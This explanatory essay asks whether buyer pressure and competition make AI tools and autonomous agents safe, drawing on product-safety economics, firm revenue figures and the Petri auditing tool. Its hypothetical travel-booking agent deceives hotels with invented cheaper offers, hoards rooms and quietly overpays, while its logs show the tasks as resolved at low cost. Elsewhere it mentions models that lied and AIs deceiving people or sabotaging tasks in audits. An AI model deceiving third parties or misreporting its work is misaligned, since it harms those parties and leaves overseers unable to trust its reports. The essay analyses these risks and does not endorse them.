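# Does market competition make AI safe? Buyers' pressure on AI tools and on autonomous agents

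## The claim and what AI developers sell

One dispute in the economics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is over how much market competition can do to make AI safe, and whether it still helps when AI systems act without a person checking each step. AI developers are companies that train AI models and either sell access to them or release them for others to run. They compete for customers, who can refuse a product, switch to a rival or insist on paying less. Market discipline is the pressure these choices put on a seller. Makers of cars and kettles face this pressure too, as well as many laws.

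### Claim and counter-claim

The claim that market competition makes AI safe rests on buyers' self-interest. Buyers don't want products that fail or do damage, so a developer whose model invents facts or damages a customer's files should lose sales to one whose model does neither. This gives each company a reason to find its own faults before its customers do. Competition also pushes prices down. Nobody has to define safe AI in advance, because buyers with very different uses find out for themselves what works safely and spend accordingly. The economist Robin Hanson holds a version of this view. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), he expects law and competition to push many suppliers towards lawful, useful AIs, and adds that the date at which powerful tools turn into "conscious agents" matters little to his analysis.

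The counter-claim is that market discipline extends only as far as buyers' choices. That is quite far while a person reads what an AI produces and decides what to do with it. Once the system acts by itself, a lot can happen before the buyer hears of it, and some of the damage may fall on people who bought nothing. The developer may also be unable to deliver what its customers want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for economists, points out that current training methods leave a system's goals opaque, so its makers cannot be sure what it is optimising. The most drastic version of the counter-claim appears in the essay *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, which argues that switching to a competing product presupposes working courts and a functioning state, and that a sufficiently powerful system could disable both. In the milder version, market discipline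 fails simply because buyers do not see what their AI did, or do not mind.

### What developers sell, and who pays

The most familiar product is the chat assistant, which people use through a website or app, either free or for a monthly fee. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had close to 100 million paying users in the third quarter of 2026, out of about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). Most users therefore pay nothing, and advertisers cover part of the bill. By the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, ChatGPT's advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells no advertising, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The difference matters to the claim because users who pay nothing can shrink the developer's audience by leaving, but they can't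 bargain over price.

Businesses often buy access to a model for use inside their own software. The software sends a request to the developer's servers, which return the model's answer, and the developer charges by usage. For example, a retailer's customer service bot may run on Claude (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of the company's revenue comes without any long-term commitment from the customer (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

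Developers also sell agents, which do a job instead of describing how to do it. Anthropic's Claude Code plans, writes, tests and corrects software, and its Claude Cowork opens files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step office tasks. OpenAI has sold a coding agent, Codex, since 2025 and is putting more of its resources into it.

Finally, some developers give models away. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them has the model. Hadfield and Koh note that users can download these "open weight" models in full and modify them as they like. Users of a downloaded model pay the developer no usage fees and have no subscription to cancel, and the developer cannot recall their copies if a fault turns up.

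The largest buyers are companies. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic $1 million or more a year, and that the five biggest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Half of the Fortune 500, the biggest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic around $100,000 a year, but this was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three companies that also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it.

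The person who talks to an AI is often several steps removed from the company that made it. A hotel guest may type into a chat window that belongs to a software firm, which rents Claude through Amazon. Each intermediary further separates whoever notices a fault from whoever could fix it. The economists Shahidi and Rusak describe the demand for agents as derived demand, meaning that a firm wants an agent to help it produce something else. They add that users weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. A buyer who mainly wants to save effort may knowingly accept somewhat worse decisions.

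### Tools and agents

A tool is an AI system whose output has no effect until a person decides to use it. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes a series of actions in the world without a person approving each one. Hadfield and Koh similarly describe agents as systems that plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight. An example instruction they borrow is to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting from $100,000. An agent in this sense need not be conscious or have wishes of its own.

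The same model can be a tool or an agent, depending on how people set it up. Claude can draft an email for somebody to read, or it can send the email. Rijo reports that in September 2026 Anthropic began to merge its chat assistant with Cowork, so that a user can go from a simple question to a long task in one conversation. A customer can therefore move from a tool to an agent without buying anything new, and perhaps without noticing.

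Some systems fall between tool and agent. Many agents ask permission for some actions, such as payments, but not for others. If a person clicks "approve" two hundred times an hour without reading, the system technically meets the definition of a tool but works as an agent in practice. The working definitions depend on whether a human decision comes between the output and its effect, so they do not require settling the dispute over whether AI systems are fundamentally tools or agents.

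### The market at the end of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the most capable models. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic books the sale as its own revenue when a cloud company resells Claude, whereas OpenAI leaves out its partners' cut of some of the sales they make. Anthropic took in only $41 million in the whole of 2023, its first year of commercial sales. In November 2026 it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

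OpenAI and Anthropic are real competitors. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic on quarterly revenue in the spring and then recovered momentum, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. The article doesn't list any safety features, though a short business story would be unlikely to cover them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic struggled that same quarter partly because people disliked several versions of its Claude Opus model while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right, buyers respond to quality within months. But both companies grew by nearly half over those three months, so Anthropic was growing more slowly than before rather than losing customers en masse.

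The claim is easy to defend on price. Anthropic states in its share prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, released at the end of September, matched the company's flagship of four weeks earlier on a test of complex software engineering, at about a fifth of the cost per task. Such figures reflect investors' money as well as competition, because investors are paying for part of what OpenAI's customers get. The company's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, which means that it spent a little over two dollars for every dollar it earned.

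Downloadable models add to the pressure. The best of them trail the best closed models by months, so a buyer who doesn't need the latest performance has a cheap alternative. Fried describes an investment in Anthropic as partly a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices while such alternatives improve. Some rivals may also be using distillation, which means querying a leading model an immense number of times and training another model on its answers. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service, and some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation.

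The leading developers also have stronger systems than the ones they sell, and use them in their own work. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI systems to improve AI systems, with the warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. When a developer uses an unsold model internally, no customer can test or refuse it, though customers may influence it indirectly through what they will pay for its successors.

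Not all the sellers are ordinary profit-seeking firms. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this legal form obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This makes it harder to tell whether such a company takes care over safety because customers pushed it to or because its founders meant to anyway.

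### Three senses of "safe"

People on either side of the argument use "safe" to mean different things, and market pressure affects some of these more than others.

In the simplest sense, an AI is safe if it works reliably for its user, for example by giving correct answers and not deleting the wrong folder. When it fails, the user suffers and usually notices.

An AI may also be safe in the sense that it does not harm users in ways they fail to notice. Hadfield and Koh observe that agents that shop for people could systematically favour certain marketplaces, or that a third party could manipulate their choices. The buyer receives the goods and sees nothing wrong, but has paid too much and would object if they knew. A confident wrong answer can be either this kind of harm or the kind users notice, depending on whether anyone catches it.

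An AI may also be safe in the sense that it does not harm people other than its user. A fraudster who pays for a chatbot to write convincing scam messages gets a product that does what he wants and does him no harm. He has no reason to complain to the developer, and his victims are not the developer's customers.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. It counts both everyday unreliability and loss of control over an AI system as malfunctions, although unreliability mostly troubles the customer and loss of control could hurt anybody. For a question about buyers, it is more useful to divide the risks by who suffers and whether the buyer finds out. These categories overlap, because harm to strangers can also hurt the seller. The report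 notes that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption.

### A travel company buys an AI

An invented travel company illustrates the differences. It arranges hotels and flights for tourists, and its clerks answer their messages. The company first buys an AI as a tool. When a customer with a room in Lisbon asks whether she can arrive two days late, the AI drafts a reply saying she can, for a fee of €60. A clerk checks the hotel's terms, sees that the fee is €90, corrects the draft and sends it. If one draft in five needs correcting, the clerks will complain within a week, and the company can try another supplier.

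A year later the company gives the whole job to an agent. The agent has access to the company's email, booking accounts and a payment card, and is instructed to keep customers happy and costs low. A similar message arrives at midnight. The agent writes to the hotel but fails to lower the fee, so it finds a room elsewhere, pays for it and cancels the first booking. In the morning a clerk sees one line in a log, which marks the request as resolved at below-average cost.

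If the agent books the wrong month, the customer will call from the hotel lobby, and the company will know that its AI is unreliable. But if the agent favours one booking site because the listings suit it, and pays 3% too much for every room, nobody will call to complain. The agent might also win discounts by telling hotels about cheaper offers that don't exist, or hold rooms in five places and cancel four on the last evening when cancellation is free. The company's figures will then look excellent, while the hotels bear the cost.

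The hotels are third parties, meaning people or firms affected by a product they neither bought nor sold. The traveller is also technically a third party, since she bought a holiday and not an AI. But the company can lose her as a customer, so it has a reason to listen to her that it doesn't have with a small hotel it may never use again.

According to Franzen, Anthropic warns investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deploys it, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of such systems. A company deploying an agent could have a clerk approve every message, payment and cancellation, but that would turn the agent back into a tool, and the company would lose most of the labour savings it had hoped for.

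## How buyers' choices make ordinary products safer

The travel company would soon replace an AI that drafted wrong replies, but it had no reason to replace an agent that overpaid for rooms without anyone noticing. Makers of juice, cars and painkillers also lose customers over some faults but not others. Market discipline needs five conditions: buyers can see how safe the product is, they suffer when it fails, they can leave, the seller has future sales to lose, and the seller can make the product safer. Most products meet these conditions only in part.

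### The five conditions

Visibility means that buyers can learn how safe a product is before purchase or soon after. Fresh juice meets this condition because people who drink contaminated juice fall ill within days. The American juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales after a 1996 E. coli outbreak that killed one person and sickened sixty, according to *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010). Cigarettes did not meet this condition for decades, because lung cancer appears long after a person starts smoking and manufacturers kept insisting that nobody had proved a link. Buyers tend to know more about widely sold products, which journalists and regulators watch closely, than about a space heater from a small local firm.

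The second condition is that the buyer suffers when the product fails. Light aircraft meet this condition because many owners fly their own planes. The manufacturer Cirrus fitted its planes with a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground if the pilot loses control, which helped it become the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes. Petrol does not meet the condition, because a tanker accident can ruin a fishing ground without harming the motorists who buy the fuel. Few motorists could even say which tanker carried their fuel.

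Exit means that buyers can stop using a product or switch to another without too much expense or difficulty. Buyers of painkillers can do this easily. When seven people died in 1982 after taking Tylenol capsules that a criminal had contaminated, the brand's market share fell from 35% to 5%, and it recovered to 24% only after the maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. New patients can also choose among brands of implanted heart defibrillators, but patients who already have one can't easily switch, because doing so requires surgery. Sales at the manufacturer Guidant fell by 19% after it recalled some of its defibrillators.

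The seller must also have future sales to lose. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) observed that roadside restaurant chains do. Travellers may never return to the same branch, but after a bad meal they can avoid the whole chain. A man who sells his old car through a classified advertisement does not face this risk, because he will probably never sell another car to anyone who has heard of him.

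Finally, the seller needs enough control over the product to make it safer. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and prevents $100 of accident losses. Buyers who understand this will pay for the guard, and the manufacturer only has to fit it. The old childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus was much harder to improve. Lawsuits against its makers rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, yet the vaccine stayed essentially the same. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) point out in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that human biology, the state of science and the regulator's rules leave vaccine makers few alternative designs. The pressure here came from courts, but pressure from customers would have met the same limits.

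### When buyers cannot tell good from bad

Akerlof showed how badly a market can work when buyers can't see the quality of what they're buying. In a dollar version of his example, used cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, with all values in that range equally common. Buyers would value each car at 50% more than its owner does, so sales could leave both sides better off. But only the owners know which cars are good, so all cars must sell at the same price.

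Suppose that price is $1,000. Only people whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. The cars on offer are therefore worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so no sensible buyer will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners who value their cars above that withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth about $560 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades. Trade would survive if buyers valued each car at more than twice what its owner did. A milder version, in which the best goods leave the market and the worst remain, is more common, and economists call it adverse selection.

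The same reasoning applies to safety. If buyers cannot tell a careful manufacturer from a careless one, they will pay both a price that reflects average care, so the careful firm has higher costs but earns no more. Akerlof also noted that when buyers judge goods by the average, all sellers share the reward for good quality, which gives each a reason to sell something worse.

His remedies include guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller, and licences like those doctors need. Brand names help too, because disappointed customers can retaliate by refusing to buy anything else with that name on it.

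### What a reputation has to be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this threat is strong enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court or regulator would enforce a promise of quality, and that buyers share information so well that a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. Even then, a firm in a perfectly competitive market would cheat. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so an honest firm earns only the normal return on future sales and gives up nothing by losing them. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the minimum quality they can check. If they want more, they must pay a price above cost, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money".

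In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) derived how prices must exceed cost to keep sellers from cutting quality before buyers notice. To state the core of the argument, let p be the price, cH the cost of making a safe product, and cL the cost of making an unsafe one that looks the same. Let r be the interest rate per period, and d the chance per period that buyers discover an unsafe product and leave for good.

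A seller who stays safe earns p − cH on each unit. If it sells one unit per period, the profits from the next period onwards are worth (p − cH)/r today, just as $10 a year forever is worth $100 at an interest rate of 10%. A seller who makes the unsafe version for one period saves cH − cL immediately, but has a chance d of losing all those future profits. Staying safe therefore pays if the saving is no greater than the expected loss:

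cH − cL ≤ d(p − cH)/r

Multiplying both sides by r and dividing by d gives

p − cH ≥ r(cH − cL)/d

The same condition applies to a seller who plans to keep making the unsafe version until someone notices. Its left-hand side is the safety premium, the margin above cost that a seller of a safe product earns and would lose if buyers found the product unsafe.

Suppose that the safe version costs 10 to make, the unsafe version costs 6, and the interest rate is 10% per period. Cutting corners then saves 4 per unit. The premium that the seller needs depends heavily on how quickly buyers find out:

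| Chance of discovery per period (d) | Premium needed | Lowest price at which staying safe pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 50 |

When discovery is certain, a premium of 0.4 is enough, because 0.4 per period forever is worth 4 today. When the chance of discovery is one in a hundred, the future profits must be worth 400 for the expected loss to reach 4, so the buyer has to pay five times what the product costs to make. Few buyers would agree to that, particularly for safety they can't see. An earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, contains the same adjustment for the chance of discovery and gives safety features as an example of something buyers find hard to judge even after purchase.

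Infrequent purchases also raise the premium. If customers buy a new model every ten years instead of every year, the interest rate per period rises from 10% to about 159%, and the premium needed rises from 0.4 to about 6.4 even if discovery is certain. A legal minimum standard lowers the premium. If the law bans any version that costs less than 9 to make, cutting corners saves only 1, and the premium needed at a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery falls from 40 to 10. Shapiro notes that such a standard helps people who want high quality but takes away a cheaper product that others would have preferred.

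The formula also assumes that the seller expects to stay in business. If everybody knows when a firm will close, it has no reason to be careful in its last period. Klein and Leffler show that it then has no reason to be careful in any earlier period either. Buyers will pay only for minimum quality in the last period, so the firm has nothing to lose by being careless in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Reputation can still keep a firm careful if buyers know that it will close one day but not when.

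### Why safer and cheaper can pull apart

Competition that makes a product cheaper can also make it less safe, because it can shrink the profit margin that gives a seller a reason to be careful. Suppose customers are certain to discover whether a product is unsafe, and a careful seller charges 10.4. A rival offers what looks like the same product for 10.1, and customers start to leave. If the careful seller matches that price, its future profits are worth only 1, while cutting corners saves it 4, so it gains from making the unsafe version even though its customers will find out.

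Klein and Leffler answer that informed buyers would refuse the cheaper offer, since they would realise that no firm has a reason to sell the safe version honestly at 10.1. Firms would then compete in other ways, such as paying for advertising or expensive shopfronts. This spending uses up the extra profit, but it also works as collateral, because a famous name is worth little once customers stop trusting it. A specialised factory that the firm could not sell at a good price works similarly. The weak point is how much buyers have to know. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that consumers are usually unsure what a product costs to make, so they can't tell whether a high price reflects a healthy premium or an inefficient firm. Somebody comparing two kettles online will often buy the cheaper one.

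Lower prices don't make products less safe when they come from lower costs. Suppose a better production method cuts the cost of the safe version from 10 to 8. Cutting corners then saves only 2, so a premium of 0.2 is enough and the safe product can sell for 8.2. Competition gives firms a strong reason to look for such methods. It is therefore hard to judge how a price cut affects safety without knowing whether the seller reduced its costs or its margin.

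Air travel suggests that price competition need not harm safety. The United States stopped controlling air fares in 1978, and the death rate on jet airlines continued its long-term decline, although the accident rate has stayed roughly flat since 1980. However, the government kept its safety rules for airlines, which kept cL in the formula high.

### What sellers lose when a product fails

Sales figures such as Odwalla's show that buyers can react strongly, but these figures come from famous cases. Economists have looked for more systematic evidence in share prices. They compare how a company's shares moved around a recall or an accident with the movement they would expect given the rest of the market. The difference estimates what investors think the event will cost the company, including lost future sales.

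Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied this method to recalls, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. They estimated that a company's value fell by about twelve times the direct cost of the recall. If that is right, fines and repair bills are a small part of what a manufacturer loses in a recall.

But a large loss after discovery doesn't deter much if discovery is unlikely. Suppose that recalling a faulty car would reduce its maker's market value by $120 million. A manager who sees a one-in-twenty chance of a recall expects to lose $6 million, so if fixing the fault in advance costs $15 million, the company does better by leaving it alone. The studies of share prices measure the size of the loss but not the chance of discovery, and they miss faults that nobody found.

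Plane crashes are useful for this research because they are hard to hide. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes that were the airline's fault from those that were not. Airlines lost value only when they were at fault. Higher insurance costs explained only part of the loss, so damage to the airlines' reputations may explain some of the rest. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, studied aircraft manufacturers. After a fatal crash that raised doubts about an aircraft's structure, its manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in value, and regulation and lawsuits did not seem to account for all of the loss.

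Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, agree that airline shares move a great deal after accidents, but attribute this to investors who treat the shares as short-term bets. They conclude that the losses give airlines no direct motive to improve safety. Mitchell and Maloney's comparison is some evidence against this view, since it is not obvious why short-term traders would care whose fault a crash was. Still, a fall in the share price is at best an incentive to be careful, and does not show whether the company responded to it.

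*The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, followed 27 car makers from 1995 to 2011. Larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. This supports the idea that manufacturers learn from public failures. It is harder to say how much buyers contributed, because regulators prompt many car recalls.

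### Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen, a large company with a valuable reputation, cheated on emissions tests for years. From about 2008, it sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software by September 2015, when American regulators exposed the scheme after university researchers had measured emissions on real journeys.

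Volkswagen owners had no way to notice their cars' excess emissions and little reason to mind, because the cars were economical and pleasant to drive while other people breathed the fumes. Most of the company's punishment came from the law rather than from buyers. The scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, mostly in fines, settlements, repairs and buybacks. In 2016, the first full year after the scandal broke, the group sold 10.3 million vehicles and overtook Toyota as the world's largest car maker.

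Boeing's case is different because its customers had a lot to lose. In 2011 the company hurried to offer the 737 MAX after its rival Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient jet. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Airlines wanted a plane their pilots could fly without costly simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

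For a while this looked like good business. Boeing's revenue passed $100 billion for the first time in 2018, the year of the first crash. Regulators around the world grounded the plane only after the second crash, and Boeing then made its first annual loss in more than two decades. Airlines still had few alternatives, because Airbus was the only other large supplier of such planes and had a waiting list of several years. In June 2019, with the 737 MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Buyers could not easily see the danger or switch suppliers, and what they asked for had helped to cause the problem. Neither company came out ahead in the end, but the decision-makers had years of good results first.

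### Would markets be enough without lawsuits?

Polinsky and Shavell argue that buyers and regulators often do enough to make product liability lawsuits unnecessary. Product liability is the legal duty of manufacturers to compensate customers whom their products injure. They accept that it may improve safety, but they count in its favour only the improvement beyond what market forces and regulation already achieve, which they expect to be small for widely sold products. Its costs, however, are large. For every dollar that victims receive through the liability system, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

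The evidence comes from three industries in which lawsuits increased sharply. Small-aircraft makers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate, which had been falling for years, fell more slowly after liability expanded. For cars, a statistical analysis of deaths between 1950 and 1988 found that liability had essentially no effect. Five case studies of particular defects, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank, suggested that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. In the third industry, childhood vaccines, the product did not change despite the many lawsuits.

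Goldberg and Zipursky reply that these studies cannot show how safe products would be if customers could never sue, because customers could sue in both of the periods compared. Injured customers usually had to prove carelessness in the earlier period and only a defect in the later one. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products. A plane has to stay in the air to be useful as well as safe, so its maker would work hard on that under any legal system. It is less clear that a toaster's maker would do the same for safety.

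Goldberg and Zipursky also object that market forces are held to a lower standard than the law. A few dramatic falls in sales do not prove that buyers keep products safe, and buyers often react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them. Lawsuits can shorten such delays by exposing internal documents and giving journalists a story, so removing lawsuits might also weaken the market's response. Polinsky and Shavell mention this effect but give it little weight. Goldberg and Zipursky add that interviews with executives of large firms in 1983 found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, although the executives often could not tell what the courts wanted.

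Goldberg and Zipursky have the stronger argument about abolishing liability, because nobody has observed a modern market without it. The success of ordinary products is also limited evidence for market discipline, since buyers, regulators and courts have all influenced those products at the same time. Polinsky and Shavell's narrower claim, that lawsuits may add little where buyers can easily see and avoid a danger, still holds. They do not extend it to people who never bought the product. A chemical company whose factory explodes may not lose a single customer, so they consider the case for liability much stronger when the victims are neighbours.

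## The case that competition makes AI tools safer

Robin Hanson makes much the same distinction for AI as Polinsky and Shavell do for factories. In his 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he argued against a proposed six-month pause in AI research. He expects the makers and users of AI to deal with most of its failures, because those failures hurt them. Where failures might hurt outsiders more, he would extend liability law and perhaps require the organisations responsible to carry insurance.

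### Hanson's premises

In Hanson's account, many organisations offer AIs, and the best AI in each field has many rivals that are about as able. A dissatisfied customer can therefore switch, which is the exit condition. He expects competition to push these organisations to make lawful, useful AIs, which assumes that they have future sales to lose. On visibility, he holds that an AI constantly reveals its values in ordinary use, and that testers can learn more by putting it in unusual situations. He also assumes seller's control, since he says that an AI's makers and customers "roughly" choose the values it acts on. When those values turn out wrong, he argues, makers and customers mostly bear the harm, which meets the condition that harm falls on the buyer.

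Hanson concludes that both groups have strong reasons to watch their systems and test them for any substantial risk of misbehaviour, even if developers are not well-meaning. But the argument depends on the word "mostly" being accurate, and he admits exceptions. Firms sometimes cheat customers in ways they can't see, or hurt everybody a little through pollution. He considers such cases rare, though Volkswagen both deceived its customers and polluted the air for about seven years.

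The essay's premise about control has the least support. A developer can aim for honesty and still end up with a model that lies, as several did in early 2025.

Hanson, who thinks it matters little when tools turn into conscious agents, compares AIs to managers who run a firm for distant owners and use some of their freedom to benefit themselves. An AI whose work is hard for its owners to follow might do the same, and the owners would have to offer it incentives, as they do with human managers. AIs may also deceive people when they can get away with it, as humans do. In both cases, Hanson would test for deception and monitor more closely when circumstances change. This approach is most convincing for tools, because a clerk who reads every draft a tool produces is already monitoring it.

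### Who pays for prevention

If makers and customers share the losses from mistakes, they still have to settle who will prevent them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a common commercial arrangement in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build it into their services. In the paper's example, which would suit the travel company, rival travel agencies use a chatbot. It gives one agency's customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages that agency's reputation.

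The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every client firm. Each client then bargains with the provider over the access fee. Next, each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and finally the clients compete for customers. All of them look ahead, so the provider knows that a safer model will earn a higher fee.

A client's cost per unit of what it sells is

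c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost that would remain after perfect training and b measures how expensive the avoidable accidents are. The provider's safety training is n, which counts the model's baseline safety as one unit, and the client's own is k. The exponent β describes how quickly accidents fall as training increases. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general training carries over only partly to any one client's business.

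A client adds training until another unit would cost more than the accidents it prevents. This gives it a target for total safety:

k + n^ρ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the client's price for a unit of training, and A measures how much profit the client loses when its costs rise. The target doesn't depend on what the provider has done. If the target is 12, the client adds 7 when the provider's training is worth 5 to it, and 2 when that training is worth 10.

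Competing clients generally set a higher target than would maximise the industry's total profits. A travel agency with fewer chatbot accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers move from one agency to another. Under the formulas, two firms selling moderately similar services (a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, with β = 1) set a target about 15% above the level that would be best for them jointly, and five firms set one about 53% above.

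This is weaker support for the claim that competition makes AI safer than it seems. Under the same formulas, the target itself falls by about 17% when the number of firms rises from two to five, because each firm then has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of training. More competition can therefore reduce the amount firms invest, even though it makes them invest more than they would jointly choose. With very many clients, the provider's own investment may become large enough to raise total safety again.

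The provider may invest too little, because it pays for all of its safety training but collects only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose it has 20 clients, receives half of the gain from each bargain through a fixed subscription, and pays the same price for training as they do. If ρ is 0.5, it buys 24 units of training, but 99 would be best for the industry. With the baseline unit added, those 24 are worth 5 to each client (the square root of 25), and each client adds 7 to reach the target of 12. If the provider bought 99 units, each client would need to add only 2. Total safety is the same in both cases, but the industry buys 164 units instead of 139 because 20 clients each do work the provider could have done once.

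In that example, the provider's low spending wastes money but doesn't make anybody less safe. The outcome is worse if clients don't make up the difference. A small travel agency is unlikely to train a model, but it can write stricter instructions for its chatbot or have a clerk check the answers.

Tsoy's main results concern competition among client firms, but Hanson's argument also relies on competition among developers, which Tsoy considers in an appendix. In that analysis, clients that can turn to another provider, or to a free downloadable model, can bargain for lower fees, but the amounts invested in safety stay the same. A better alternative strengthens the client's position however safe the provider's model is, so it does not change what an extra unit of safety is worth to either side. Clients that actually run the downloadable model generally end up with less total safety, because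 no provider is investing on their behalf.

The model covers lower-impact errors, whose frequency falls predictably with more training data, and excludes catastrophes. It also assumes that clients bear the cost of accidents and know how safe an AI model is. Its results therefore apply best where Hanson's premises already hold.

Tsoy's bargains settle only the fee, but real business customers also want protection from particular risks. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright lawsuits over what its Copilot assistants produced. Google made a similar promise in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. These are guarantees of the kind Akerlof described, since only the seller can inspect the training data. The promises probably spread quickly because corporate lawyers knew exactly which risk they feared and could ask every supplier about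 it. Customers would find it harder to write a contract clause against a chatbot that flatters its users.

### Lower prices

Prices have continued to fall as models have improved. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic cut the price of its most capable model by 20% in November 2026. Customers now pay $8 instead of $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they send to the model, and $40 instead of $50 per million tokens it writes. The new model also scored higher on benchmarks than the one it replaced, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it is up to 30% faster.

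The cost of a finished task is a better measure than the price per token, because one model may need more tokens than another to do the same job. That cost has fallen too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5, released in June, on agentic coding tests at roughly half the cost per task.

Shapiro's formula implies that such savings are less worrying when they come from lower costs rather than thinner margins. Faster output and cheaper tasks suggest that at least some of them come from lower costs.

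### Misbehaviour in successive models

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given developers powerful incentives to build better tools for finding and fixing misalignment, which is when an AI doesn't behave as its makers and users intend. People who worry about competition often fear a different race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals might. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting mistakes, and that each correction makes the next one easier.

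Rinehart's evidence comes from automated audits, particularly those run with Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released publicly in October 2025. A researcher writes a short scenario, such as one where the model being tested works as a shopping assistant on the dark web. An AI auditor acts out the scenario over several turns and tries to get the model to lie, help a criminal or sabotage its task. Another AI then reads the transcript and scores the model's behaviour.

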